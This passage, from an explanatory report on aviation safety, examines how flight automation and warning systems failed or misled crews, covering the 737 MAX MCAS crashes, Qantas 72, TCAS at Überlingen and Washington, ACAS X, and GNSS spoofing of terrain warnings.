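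The malfunction also didn't look like the runaway stabilizer that Boeing expected the crew to recognize. A runaway stabilizer keeps moving, while MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and started again later. Indonesia's investigators thought that pilots who did not know about MCAS might mistake it for the speed trim system, which routinely moves the stabilizer. In a simulator, the investigators found that the column became too heavy to move after two activations without any correction. Two full activations turn the stabilizer by 5 degrees, which would have taken more than eight activations of the original MCAS.

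### Ethiopian Airlines 302

A week after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle of attack readings, and the FAA followed with an emergency directive the next day. Neither named MCAS. Boeing described it to airlines in a separate message on 10 November, after some asked for more information. In January 2019, Boeing still argued that MCAS did not need to be in the manual.

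Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, in clear weather, with 157 people on board. Soon after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to about 75 degrees, which no airliner in a normal climb could reach. The stick shaker started, the speed and altitude displays disagreed, and after the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down.

This crew did use the cutout switches, about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. But they had only partly corrected the trim by then, and the engines were still at take-off thrust, so the aircraft was nose-heavy and accelerating. With the motor disconnected, a 737 pilot has to move the stabilizer by turning a wheel by hand. The faster the aircraft flies with its stabilizer out of position, the harder the wheel is to turn against the force of the air. The crew could not turn it. They reconnected the motor and briefly trimmed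 up. MCAS then activated for the fourth and last time, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off.

### How much the crews and mechanics mattered

Indonesia's investigators criticized more than the aircraft's design. According to *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019), their report names nine contributing factors and treats Boeing as the catalyst for an accident that would not have happened without the other factors. *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* (Creedy, 2019) also lists errors by Lion Air's pilots and mechanics alongside the failures of design and certification. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the sensor, and the airline's mechanics installed it without discovering the error.

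The same aircraft's previous flight is the best evidence that a crew could survive the failure. MCAS activated then too, but a third pilot was traveling in the cockpit, and the crew used the cutout switches, trimmed by hand and landed safely at Jakarta. Their entry in the technical log didn't mention that the stick shaker had activated or that they had used the switches. If they had reported both, the aircraft might not have flown the next morning.

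In their final report on the second crash, published in December 2022, Ethiopian investigators blamed the repeated commands from MCAS, which they said had made the aircraft unrecoverable. The NTSB agreed that MCAS belonged in the statement of cause, but argued that a crew following the procedures of the time could have recovered, and that the report should have examined how the pilots managed thrust and trim. The Ethiopian investigators attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought an object, probably a bird, had hit it.

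The NTSB was probably right that the Ethiopian crew had a chance. If they had reduced thrust and fully corrected the trim before using the switches, their problem would have been much easier. But the NTSB had itself given the strongest reply in 2019, when it compared the two accidents with the earlier Lion Air flight and found that the three crews had responded in three different ways, none of them as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB added that designers should limit the consequences of human error.

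One of the three crews kept control, and it had an extra pilot to help. If real crews perform this way, a safety assessment that assumes every crew will respond correctly within four seconds is unsound. Mistakes by pilots and mechanics help explain why these two aircraft crashed, but they do not justify a design that tolerated mistakes so poorly. Euronews (2019), reporting on the Indonesian findings, noted that the pilots had never been told how to respond quickly to a malfunction of the system.

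### Three units and a badly timed spike

Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when one of its three air data inertial reference units began sending false values. These units process sensor readings, including speed, altitude and angle of attack. The ATSB's *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011) traces the nose-down commands that followed to the way the flight control computers combined data from the three units.

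The computers compared the three angle of attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those moved well away from the other two values, the computers kept using the last good figure for 1.2 seconds. A brief spike would be over by then, and a unit whose reading stayed wrong would be locked out. The designers had not allowed for a second spike at the moment the 1.2 seconds ended.

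Suppose that the true angle is 2 degrees and the spikes reach 50 (the numbers are illustrative).

| Time after the first spike | Reading from unit 1 | Value the computers use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 50° | 2°, the last good value |
| 0.5 seconds | 2° | 2°, still the stored value |
| 1.2 seconds | 50° again | 26°, the average of units 1 and 2 |

An A330 at an angle of attack of 26 degrees would be deep in a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down. Taking the middle of the three readings, as the A330 did with airspeed, would have rejected the spike whatever its timing. Airbus presumably averaged the first two because sensors on opposite sides of the nose give slightly different readings when the aircraft flies a little sideways.

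The crew had two minutes of warning but little useful information. The autopilot disconnected, and stall and overspeed warnings sounded together, although the aircraft was close to neither condition. The captain's speed and altitude displays fluctuated, so he flew by the standby instruments. The crew received a message that the inertial part of unit 1 had failed, but none about its air data or any problem with the flight controls.

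Then the nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon. The captain pulled back at once, but for about two seconds the aircraft did not respond. Nearly everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped again, more gently. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, and the crew diverted to Learmonth, on Australia's west coast.

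On the A330, a hard limit acting on false data overrode a pilot who was right, as critics of such limits fear. But the false command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft had plenty of height. It sank 690 feet before the captain brought it back to its cruising altitude. The A330's defenses failed to block the spike in the data but kept its effect short, while nothing in the MAX's software stopped MCAS from starting again.

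The ATSB considered a worse outcome very unlikely and classed the event, which injured 119 people, as hazardous. The rules allow about one failure at that level per 10 million flight hours. A330s and similar A340s had flown 28 million hours with only this one case, so the design met the standard, although one event is too few to estimate the rate closely and the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all failed to reveal the flaw.

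Nobody established why the unit malfunctioned. The investigators could neither confirm nor rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had hit a chip. The unit's processor seems to have attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so that an altitude, for example, could be sent out as an angle of attack. The ATSB found only three cases in 128 million hours of operation, but two of them involved this unit, which had also malfunctioned on the same aircraft in 2006. It had worked normally again after it was switched off and on, much as the Turkish altimeter computer passed its self-test.

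Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with such a unit, then rewrote the software that processes angle-of-attack data. The maker of the units committed to improving their self-tests, which had not been designed to catch this type of error.

### What more sensors can do

With two angle-of-attack sensors, a computer can detect that one is wrong but not which one, so it can only stop using both. That would have been enough for MCAS, because an airliner rarely needs it and switching it off in an ordinary climb does no harm. The A330's flight control computers need the angle of attack all the time, so they need a third source to identify which of the others to reject.

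Three sources help only if they fail separately and the software compares them well. The speed probes on Air France 447 failed together, as did the receivers at Munich. On Qantas 72, two of the three units were right throughout, but the software still used the third. More sensors would not have helped on that flight, because the computers already had the information they needed.

### A pitch-down without a false sensor

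Redundant sensors also cannot help if the fault is in the computer that uses them. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet. The weather was clear and the air smooth, according to an NTSB text reproduced in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026). With the autopilot on, the nose suddenly dropped. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

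AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, citing the NTSB's preliminary report of 29 January 2026, reports that the aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four cabin crew had minor injuries. The BEA's notice, based on early information from the American authorities, says the drop probably happened as one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) took over from another. These computers turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces.

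On 28 November Airbus told airlines that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the ELACs. The warning covered about 6,000 aircraft, over half of the A320 family in service, and EASA ordered airlines to act before the next normal flight. For most aircraft the fix was to go back to an earlier software version, which took a few hours. Some older ones needed new hardware. EASA also barred airlines from putting an affected ELAC back into a corrected aircraft.

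Airbus proposed the radiation explanation, and the NTSB had not determined a cause when it published its preliminary report. The explanation is plausible, since the ATSB had already called particle strikes a continuing risk for aircraft electronics in its report on Qantas 72. But if older software on the same computers solves the problem, radiation cannot be the whole explanation. The newer version was evidently worse at catching corrupted data. Airbus and its regulators acted much faster than Boeing and the FAA had after Lion Air 610, restricting thousands of aircraft within a month of an event in which nobody was seriously hurt.

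### The MCAS redesign and the rules since

Boeing changed the three features that had made MCAS dangerous. In a statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing said that MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never move the stabilizer further than the pilot could counter with the column.

Boeing had already fitted the KC-46, a US Air Force refueling tanker, with a version of MCAS that had similar safeguards.

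| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX as certified in 2017 | 737 MAX after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack sensors | At least two | One at a time | Two, which must agree |
| Activations | Once | Repeated | Once in response to a false reading |
| Authority | Limited | Up to 2.5 degrees each time | Limited to what the column can override |
| Pilot's remedy | Pull back on the column | Trim against it, then use the cutout switches | Pull back on the column |

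The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it. It required the new software, a working sensor disagreement message and simulator training, which Boeing had tried hard to avoid. Xinhua's *Boeing responds to house committee report on 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing said it had also adopted many outside recommendations in its general design process.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires airliner manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. This closes the gap that let Boeing keep its simulator results to itself, at least for systems like MCAS. The act also requires the FAA to review and validate a manufacturer's assumptions about human behavior before delegating approval of a safety assessment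 to the company. For the MAX, the FAA had delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing by November 2016, and it delegated final approval of the stabilizer assessment a month later.

The law did not replace the four seconds with another number. Under the FAA's 2024 circular on system safety, manufacturers should consider a late response or none, which would have required Boeing to address the result of its 2012 test. But manufacturers may still treat a reasonable response as certain in the calculation.

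## Collision warnings: Überlingen 2002 and Washington 2025

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) warns pilots when another aircraft comes dangerously close and, if the danger grows, instructs them to climb or descend. The pilots carry out the instruction themselves, so its designers, like Boeing's with MCAS, had to assume how crews would respond, in this case two crews in different aircraft who may never have spoken to each other. Over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, one crew followed TCAS while the other followed an air traffic controller, and the aircraft collided, killing 71 people. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67. They were so close to the ground that TCAS, by design, gave the airliner's crew no instruction.

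### From transponder replies to instructions

TCAS works without help from the ground. About once a second it sends a radio signal to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same units that answer air traffic control radar, and they reply with each aircraft's altitude. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay before the reply and gets a rough bearing from a directional antenna. It cannot detect an aircraft whose transponder is off.

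The computer divides the distance between the two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate how long they have until they are closest. Time measures the danger better than distance does. Two airliners closing head-on at 900 knots have 20 seconds left when they are 5 nautical miles apart, while two aircraft closing at 200 knots have 20 seconds left when they are just over 1 nautical mile apart. When aircraft converge very slowly, the estimate is misleadingly long, so TCAS also alerts below a minimum distance. It ignores aircraft that will pass at a safe height above or below.

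The first warning is a traffic advisory. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic," and the other aircraft's symbol on the display changes shape and color. Pilots should look for the aircraft but must not maneuver on this warning alone. If the danger increases, TCAS II, the version on airliners, issues a resolution advisory, such as "Climb, climb" or "Descend, descend." It also colors the vertical speed scale to show which rates are safe. TCAS gives only vertical instructions because it measures bearing too imprecisely to work out a safe turn.

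When both aircraft have TCAS II, their computers exchange messages so that one crew gets an advisory to climb and the other to descend. If both computers choose the same direction at the same instant, the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The United States required TCAS after an airliner and a small private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. Caleb Wagner told the NTSB's board in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026) that certain commercial aircraft have had to carry TCAS II since 1993.

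### One climb and one descent

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154M with 69 people on board and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were approaching the same point near Lake Constance, both at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft. Fifty seconds before the collision, each crew received a traffic advisory. According to SKYbrary's account, *T154 / B752, en-route, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, the controller noticed the conflict seven seconds later and told the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet. Its crew had been descending for two seconds when TCAS issued a climb advisory. The 757's crew received the matching advisory to descend and followed it promptly.

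The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. The cockpit transcript in the BFU's appendices records one of them saying "It says 'climb'" and another replying "He is guiding us down." The controller then repeated his instruction. The aviation journalist David Learmount suggests this may have confirmed the crew's decision to keep descending. The crew also ignored a later advisory to climb faster. They acknowledged the controller's instruction without mentioning TCAS, so he did not know he was contradicting it. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

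Each aircraft had descended about 1,110 feet. The table shows roughly how far apart they would have been if their crews had acted differently, assuming a climbing Tupolev would have averaged 1,500 feet per minute for 30 seconds.

| Boeing 757 | Tupolev | Vertical distance when they crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Descends, following TCAS | Climbs, following TCAS | About 1,850 feet |
| Stays level, ignoring TCAS | Descends, following the controller | About 1,100 feet |
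| Descends, following TCAS | Stays level, ignoring both | About 1,100 feet |
| Descends, following TCAS | Descends, following the controller | None |

The aircraft would have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. The 757's crew descended, as their training required, but this was safe only if the other aircraft did not also descend. Coordination between the TCAS computers could not guarantee that, because a pilot can follow someone else's instruction instead.

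TCAS could already reverse an advisory if the other aircraft was moving the wrong way. It did not do so at Überlingen because the two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude, a case the software of the time handled poorly. A later version, 7.1, has better reversal logic.

### Giving TCAS priority

Before the accident, International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) rules let pilots decide whether to follow a resolution advisory and barred controllers from interfering once a pilot had reported one. The Tupolev's operations manual described the controller's instructions as the main protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so the crew had some basis for following the controller instead of TCAS.

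The BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) names two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the advisory. It also blames the incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS, and the Swiss air navigation company for tolerating one controller working alone at night while a colleague rested. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the investigators criticized everyone involved except the 757's pilots.

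When the aircraft collided, EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic agency, was already preparing its *ACAS Bulletin* (2002), which describes an earlier case of the same danger. A Boeing 737 and an ATR 72 turboprop were flying toward each other in cloud at 7,000 feet. When they were less than 5 nautical miles apart, the controller, who was busy with another conflict, told the 737 to descend, the opposite of its resolution advisory.

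In November 2003 ICAO changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory at once, even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, for example by flying it into terrain. They must never maneuver in the direction opposite to the advisory.

In the last half minute before a possible collision, TCAS has fresher data than a controller, whose radar picture may be several seconds old, and it can instruct both crews at the same moment. It also works when the controller is busy. Controllers do have information that TCAS lacks, such as where they are about to send a third aircraft, and TCAS issues some unnecessary advisories, especially when an aircraft climbs rapidly before leveling off 1,000 feet below another. Even so, a rule that put the controller first would have saved the aircraft at Überlingen only if the 757's crew had also waited for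 instructions, and the controller had given them none.

Under the rule, pilots must obey an automatic instruction without checking it first, which would have been dangerous on the 737 MAX. The rule is more defensible for collision warnings because the pilots keep control of the aircraft throughout. A mistaken advisory also usually changes the aircraft's altitude by only a few hundred feet, though that matters more near the ground.

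### "Traffic, traffic" over the Potomac

PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet from Wichita, was approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport on the evening of 29 January 2025 with 64 people on board. The controller asked its crew to land on runway 33 instead of runway 1, which meant turning right off the straight approach and then back left across the Potomac River. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was following the river south on a training flight, its pilots wearing night vision goggles. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reconstructs the last two minutes before the collision.

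| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 117 | The controller tells the helicopter's crew about the jet, 6.5 nautical miles away. Poor reception cuts out the word "circling." The instructor pilot reports it in sight and offers to stay clear by eye. |
| 26 | A conflict alert goes off in the control tower. |
| 20 | The controller asks the helicopter's crew whether they can see the jet. At about the same time, the jet's crew hear "Traffic, traffic." |
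| 17 | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of its pilots briefly presses a transmit switch and blocks the words. |
| 15 | The instructor again reports an aircraft in sight, without having positively identified the jet. |
| 1 | The jet's crew see the helicopter and pull up hard. |

The traffic advisory was the only warning the jet's crew received from TCAS. It came about 19 seconds before the collision, when the two aircraft were about 1 nautical mile apart and closing at about 200 knots. FAA guidance estimates that it takes about 12.5 seconds for a pilot to identify an approaching aircraft, recognize the danger and react, and for the aircraft to respond. That left the crew six or seven seconds to find the helicopter's lights among those of the city.

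The warning did not indicate where to look. The crew would have had to find the helicopter on a display inside the cockpit, where its symbol did not show which way it was heading, and then search outside. They were in the final turn, slowing and lining up with a short runway in gusty wind. When another PSA crew received the advisory at this point in a simulator and searched for the traffic, they drifted too high and abandoned the landing. Both pilots rated the workload intolerable.

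### Why there was no instruction

TCAS stops issuing resolution advisories once a descending aircraft reaches 900 feet above the ground. The jet was at 448 feet when the traffic advisory sounded, too low for a resolution advisory. The spoken traffic advisory stops at 400 feet, so the crew would not have heard it had the jet been 50 feet lower. Investigators asked five PSA pilots at what height resolution advisories stop, and only one knew.

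Wagner describes the limits as a trade-off to reduce nuisance alerts. When engineers set them, TCAS could not detect whether an aircraft near the runway was flying or waiting to take off, so traffic on the ground set off resolution advisories in arriving aircraft. Modern transponders can transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, so many of these alerts can be avoided, but nobody lowered the limits.

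TCAS still gives other nuisance alerts. Near an airport, pilots often keep clear of each other by eye and accept smaller distances than TCAS allows for. An advisory may then force a crew to abandon a safe landing and fly among other traffic at low altitude and low speed. An advisory to descend could be worse, because the aircraft might hit the ground.

The limits are reasonable if few aircraft fly under an approach path and someone reliably keeps them away from landing traffic. Neither condition held at Washington. Helicopter Route 4 ran along the east bank of the river, beneath the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a landing airliner, and closer if it flew further out over the river. The Black Hawk was over the river and too high, at about 278 feet. The NTSB found that the Army had not made sure its pilots knew how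 much error their altimeters were allowed to have.

The route was not meant to separate helicopters from airliners. Several Army pilots thought it was, because the permitted altitudes became lower near the airport. The FAA was supposed to review the route chart every year but could produce no records of these reviews. NTSB investigators found that between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on this route or the adjoining one came within 1,000 feet of an airplane 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times.

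Separation therefore depended almost entirely on pilots seeing each other at night, and TCAS could not act as a backup where the aircraft were closest. The probable causes named by the NTSB included the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to act on the data, the air traffic system's overreliance on visual separation, and the helicopter crew's ineffective use of visual separation. The NTSB listed the limits of the warning systems as a contributing factor.

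### What lower limits would cost

The control tower's conflict alert shows what can happen when designers suppress too few warnings. Researchers estimate that 81 to 87 percent of such alerts are nuisances, and in the half hour before the accident the alarm was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. All the alerts look and sound alike, however serious the conflict. The controller responded to the one before the collision within about six seconds, by asking a question. Pilots who received resolution advisories on many ordinary landings might likewise hesitate over a real one, which Überlingen showed can be fatal.

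The case against the present limits is still stronger than the case for them. Ground traffic, one of the original reasons for the limits, is no longer much of an obstacle to changing them. The danger of descending into the ground does not require blocking all advisories either, because TCAS has separate, higher limits for advisories to descend. A system could keep blocking those while allowing advisories to climb, and airline pilots already practice climbing away from a landing.

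Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested lower altitude limits for TCAS resolution advisories by simulating the accident at least 100 times for each setup, with slightly different errors in the position data. They counted near collisions, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Allowing advisories down to 300 feet cut the risk by more than 65 percent. The jet was still above 300 feet when its crew pulled up, but it had descended through 400 feet roughly 14 seconds before the collision, so a 400-foot limit would have left much less time.

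These simulations measure only the benefit of lower limits. The simulated pilots obey every resolution advisory after five seconds, and the simulations include no ordinary landings that an unnecessary advisory could disrupt. Estimating that disruption would require a large sample of normal approaches, including some at airports as crowded as Washington's. The NTSB was right to ask the FAA to evaluate lower limits before requiring them.

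### ACAS X

A newer system, ACAS X, could reduce nuisance alerts and so make lower limits easier to accept. TCAS chooses advisories with rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers specified how aircraft are likely to move and how undesirable each outcome is, and a computer worked out the best choice for every situation in advance. The aircraft carries these choices on board in a large table.

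Each entry in the table describes a situation by the height difference between the aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the time until they are close horizontally, and any advisory already in force. For every possible advisory, including none, the table gives an expected cost. A near collision costs a great deal, an alert costs a little, and reversing an earlier advisory costs something in between. The computation starts from the moment when the aircraft are closest and works backward in short steps, using the equation

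J(s) = minimum over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′) ].

Here J(s) is the lowest expected cost from situation s, c(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the situation one step later will be s′. The sum covers every situation that could follow.

The following example uses invented numbers and ignores later decisions. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 points for a near collision and 50 for an alert. If the chance of a near collision is one in 1,000 without an advisory and one in 10,000 with an advisory to climb, the average penalty is 10 points without the advisory and 51 with it, so the system doesn't issue it. If the chances are one in 20 and one in 200, the average penalties are 500 and 100, so the system issues the advisory. The full calculation also includes the option of waiting a second and deciding again, which often makes an early alert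 unnecessary.

In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation about once a second and allows for its uncertainty by averaging the costs of several nearby entries. It then picks the cheapest advisory that is compatible with the other aircraft's. It uses transponder replies like TCAS, but also receives the position and velocity that many aircraft broadcast through a system called ADS-B. The NTSB describes its models as based on machine learning, though the table comes from an optimization that engineers can repeat and inspect, and it does not change in flight. (Researchers have also compressed such tables into neural networks.)

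The table's quality depends on the assumptions behind it. The model treats changes in vertical speed as random, with small changes more likely than large ones, and assumes that pilots usually respond within several seconds. Its designers also had to decide how many unnecessary alerts to accept to prevent one near collision. Deliberately flying opposite to the system's advice, as the Tupolev's crew did, is far from typical behavior, although ACAS X can update its advice every second as the other aircraft moves.

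FAA studies cited by the NTSB found that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, improves safety by 20 percent over TCAS and produces 65 percent fewer alerts. These figures are averages from simulations of recorded encounters. No airline has yet used the system in service, so nobody knows how pilots will respond to it.

At Washington, ACAS Xa would have given the jet's crew their traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier but still no resolution advisory, because it has the same altitude limits as TCAS. When its resolution advisories were allowed down to 300 feet, it reduced the risk of a near collision by more than 90 percent compared with TCAS at its present limits. A draft helicopter version, ACAS Xr, reduced the risk by more than 50 percent when engineers simulated it on the Black Hawk with the jet's TCAS unchanged.

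Engineers completed the standards for ACAS Xa in 2018, but Europe did not accept the system until March 2025, and Boeing and Airbus would not install equipment they could not certify there. The FAA stopped approving new TCAS designs in 2022, but manufacturers may keep producing existing ones indefinitely, and no regulation requires airlines to switch to ACAS Xa.

### Recommendations and legislation

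The FAA removed the section of Route 4 near the airport in March 2025, days after the NTSB urged it to stop helicopters from using that section while airplanes used runway 33. In February 2026 the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 further recommendations. It asked for ACAS X on new and existing airliners, for ACAS Xr, once its standard is ready, on helicopters near the busiest airports, and for traffic advisories that include the other aircraft's position. It also asked that every aircraft required to broadcast its position through ADS-B carry a receiver and display (ADS-B In).

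In an NTSB simulation, ADS-B In would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision, 40 seconds earlier than TCAS did, and again at 35 seconds. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position because its transponder was set incorrectly, but ground stations could have relayed its position from radar. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could have displayed a warning 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots rarely looked at them when flying low, and their helmets could not receive the tablets' audio.

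Congress has disagreed about how to require this equipment. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would have mandated ADS-B In directly. It fell one vote short in the House in February 2026 after the Pentagon withdrew its support over costs and security, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. In April the House voted 396 to 10 for its own bill, the ALERT Act. That bill would have the FAA write rules for newer systems such as ACAS Xa and require collision-prevention equipment on other civil aircraft by the end of 2031, according to AVweb's *House Set To Vote on ALERT Act Next Week* (2026). Victims' families objected that the technology was not ready to install and that operators would ask for waivers.

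On 17 November 2026, leaders of the House and Senate transportation committees announced an agreement in principle that includes the ADS-B In requirement. Walsh (2026), in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate*, reports that they had not yet settled the rules for military aircraft, and Congress still had to pass the legislation. ADS-B In would help pilots find traffic sooner, but it does not instruct them to climb or descend. A crew flying as low as flight 5342's could receive such an instruction only if the FAA also lowered the altitude limits.

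## False satellite signals and false terrain warnings

Airliners get their position and the time largely from navigation satellites. Since February 2022, interference with these signals has grown around conflict zones. The aircraft haven't changed since regulators approved them, and their receivers work as well as before, but their designers assumed a different radio environment. Crews have seen clocks jump to another date and maps show the aircraft in the wrong place. They have also heard urgent warnings to climb away from mountains that weren't there.

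Military forces cause most of the serious deliberate interference, according to *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) from IATA, the airlines' trade association. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide from the air traffic control industry, explains that civil flights, which are not the target, are affected mainly because they fly over or near conflicts.

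### Jamming and spoofing

Global navigation satellite systems, or GNSS, include the American GPS and Europe's Galileo. Their signals are very weak when they reach an aircraft, and most carry nothing that lets a receiver verify who sent them. Raphael Monstein, a researcher in Zurich, and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that experts had known of this vulnerability since at least the early 1990s, while the world came to depend increasingly on the signals.

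Jamming drowns out satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing uses imitation signals to make the receiver calculate a false position, altitude or time. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems report that they have lost GPS. The American business aviation association NBAA (2024) notes that spoofing is harder to spot because the aircraft's systems still treat the wrong data as valid. According to EASA's July safety bulletin, *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), no alert shows the crew which of the two they are facing. But jamming often comes first, so a crew that loses GPS has some reason to expect false positions next.

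### How a false position spreads

Boeing engineer Tim Murphy (2026) explains in *GNSS RFI* that some aircraft systems compare the satellite position with other sensors before using it. Engineers designed these checks to catch failed signals, not counterfeit ones, and Murphy says nobody has measured how well they work against spoofing. Other systems check little or nothing, and many functions use the satellite time without any cross-check.

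| System | What it uses satellite data for | What false data can do |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management system | Working out where the aircraft is on its route | Shift the map, or turn the aircraft off its cleared route |
| Clock | Setting the time and date | Upset fuel calculations and cause the aircraft to discard text messages from controllers |
| Transponder | Broadcasting the aircraft's position through ADS-B | Give controllers and other aircraft a false position |
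| Terrain warning system | Finding the aircraft's place on a stored map of the ground | Set off a false warning, or prevent a real one |

A second satellite receiver helps little because it picks up the same false signals, just as all three receivers at Munich picked up the same distorted landing beam. A crew may learn more by comparing unrelated instruments. For example, if the false position stays in one place, the displayed ground speed can drop toward zero while the airspeed remains normal.

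### "Pull up" at cruising altitude

The oldest terrain warning systems relied on the radio altimeter, which gives little notice of a steep slope ahead. Modern systems, known as TAWS or by the trade name EGPWS, also project the aircraft's path across a stored terrain map and call "Pull up" if the path meets the ground. Pilots learn to climb at once, without first checking whether the warning is right.

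Spoofing can set off the "pull up" warning in cruise. An aircraft at 37,000 feet is nearly 8,000 feet higher than the summit of Everest, so a false altitude presumably contributes as well as a false position. EASA reports that some crews have responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. Cruising aircraft may be only 1,000 feet apart vertically, a gap that a climb of 3,000 feet per minute closes in 20 seconds. The "pull up" warning also takes priority over traffic alerts, which makes sense when the terrain is real, but a false warning can hold back a traffic alert when the crew most needs it.

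In *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing* (2024), Christina Clausnitzer of the FAA writes that pilots can either ignore the warning or follow their training and make the mandatory maneuver, perhaps several times on one flight. They cannot mute the voice or turn it down, and Clausnitzer lists desensitization among the results. A working group organized by OPSGROUP, a membership organization for people in flight operations, considered the damage to terrain warnings its greatest safety concern. According to AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024), the group's members saw an "increasing normalization of risk" and feared that it could undo decades of progress in preventing crashes into terrain.

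Some crews may switch the look-ahead function off. OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) recommends this only at cruising altitude and with an approved procedure. The crew then has to remember to switch it back on before the descent, when a terrain warning could save them.

Faults caused by false satellite signals can outlast the interference. In the typical case Clausnitzer describes, the aircraft leaves the affected area, the receiver finds the true signals and everything appears to correct itself. But some systems have not recovered, and the false terrain warnings begin only then. A crew could therefore get a false warning, or miss a real one, on approach to an airport far from any conflict. According to IATA, data from about 370,000 flights indicate that receivers often take more than 30 minutes to recover.

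Recovery also depends on which data were wrong. According to Boeing's monitoring software, 92 percent of affected flights recovered from all symptoms before landing, and about 7,200 did not. When the time or date was wrong, only 77 percent recovered.

### Counting the affected flights

Published counts differ widely, mainly because they measure different things. IATA's rate is based on data recorded by the aircraft of more than 300 operators and covers GPS losses but not spoofing. Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* gives figures from a separate IATA database of incident reports. EASA (2026) lists the affected flight information regions, the blocks that make up the world's airspace. OPSGROUP's *Technical Guide GPS Spoofing* (2024) estimates the number of spoofed flights.

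| Source | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IATA | GPS losses per 1,000 flights | 28.1 in 2021, 56.1 in 2024, 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |
| Engineering News | Incidents in IATA's report database, 2025 compared with 2023 | Jamming up 67 percent, spoofing up 193 percent |
| Murphy | Monitored Boeing 777 and 787 flights with any GPS symptom, June 2024 to May 2025 | 90,532 of 305,510, or about 30 percent |
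| EASA | Regions affected in the 30 days to 25 November 2026 | 49 |
| OPSGROUP | Spoofed flights per day | About 300 in January 2024, about 1,500 in August 2024 |

Boeing's 30 percent is much higher than IATA's rate, but Boeing monitored long-haul aircraft, which cross many regions, and counted mild symptoms such as receiving signals from too few satellites. Position errors affected 19 percent of the flights with symptoms and time errors 9 percent, or roughly 6 and 3 percent of all monitored flights. Interference is routine in the worst-affected places. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* cites a report by Sweden and five neighboring countries that interference affected more than 27 percent of flights in their region in April 2025.

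IATA's rate of GPS losses barely rose in 2025, but the problem may still be growing, because the rate can miss spoofing that leaves a receiver with a wrong position rather than none. Incident reports cover spoofing, but they depend on people choosing to file them. European airlines may now choose not to report jamming that had no effect on safety, because authorities were struggling to process the reports, but EASA still wants every case of spoofing reported.

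EASA's list relies mainly on a quality rating that aircraft broadcast with their position. A spoofed receiver may still report a good rating, so EASA also looks for aircraft that appear to move at impossible speeds.

### What a warning is worth

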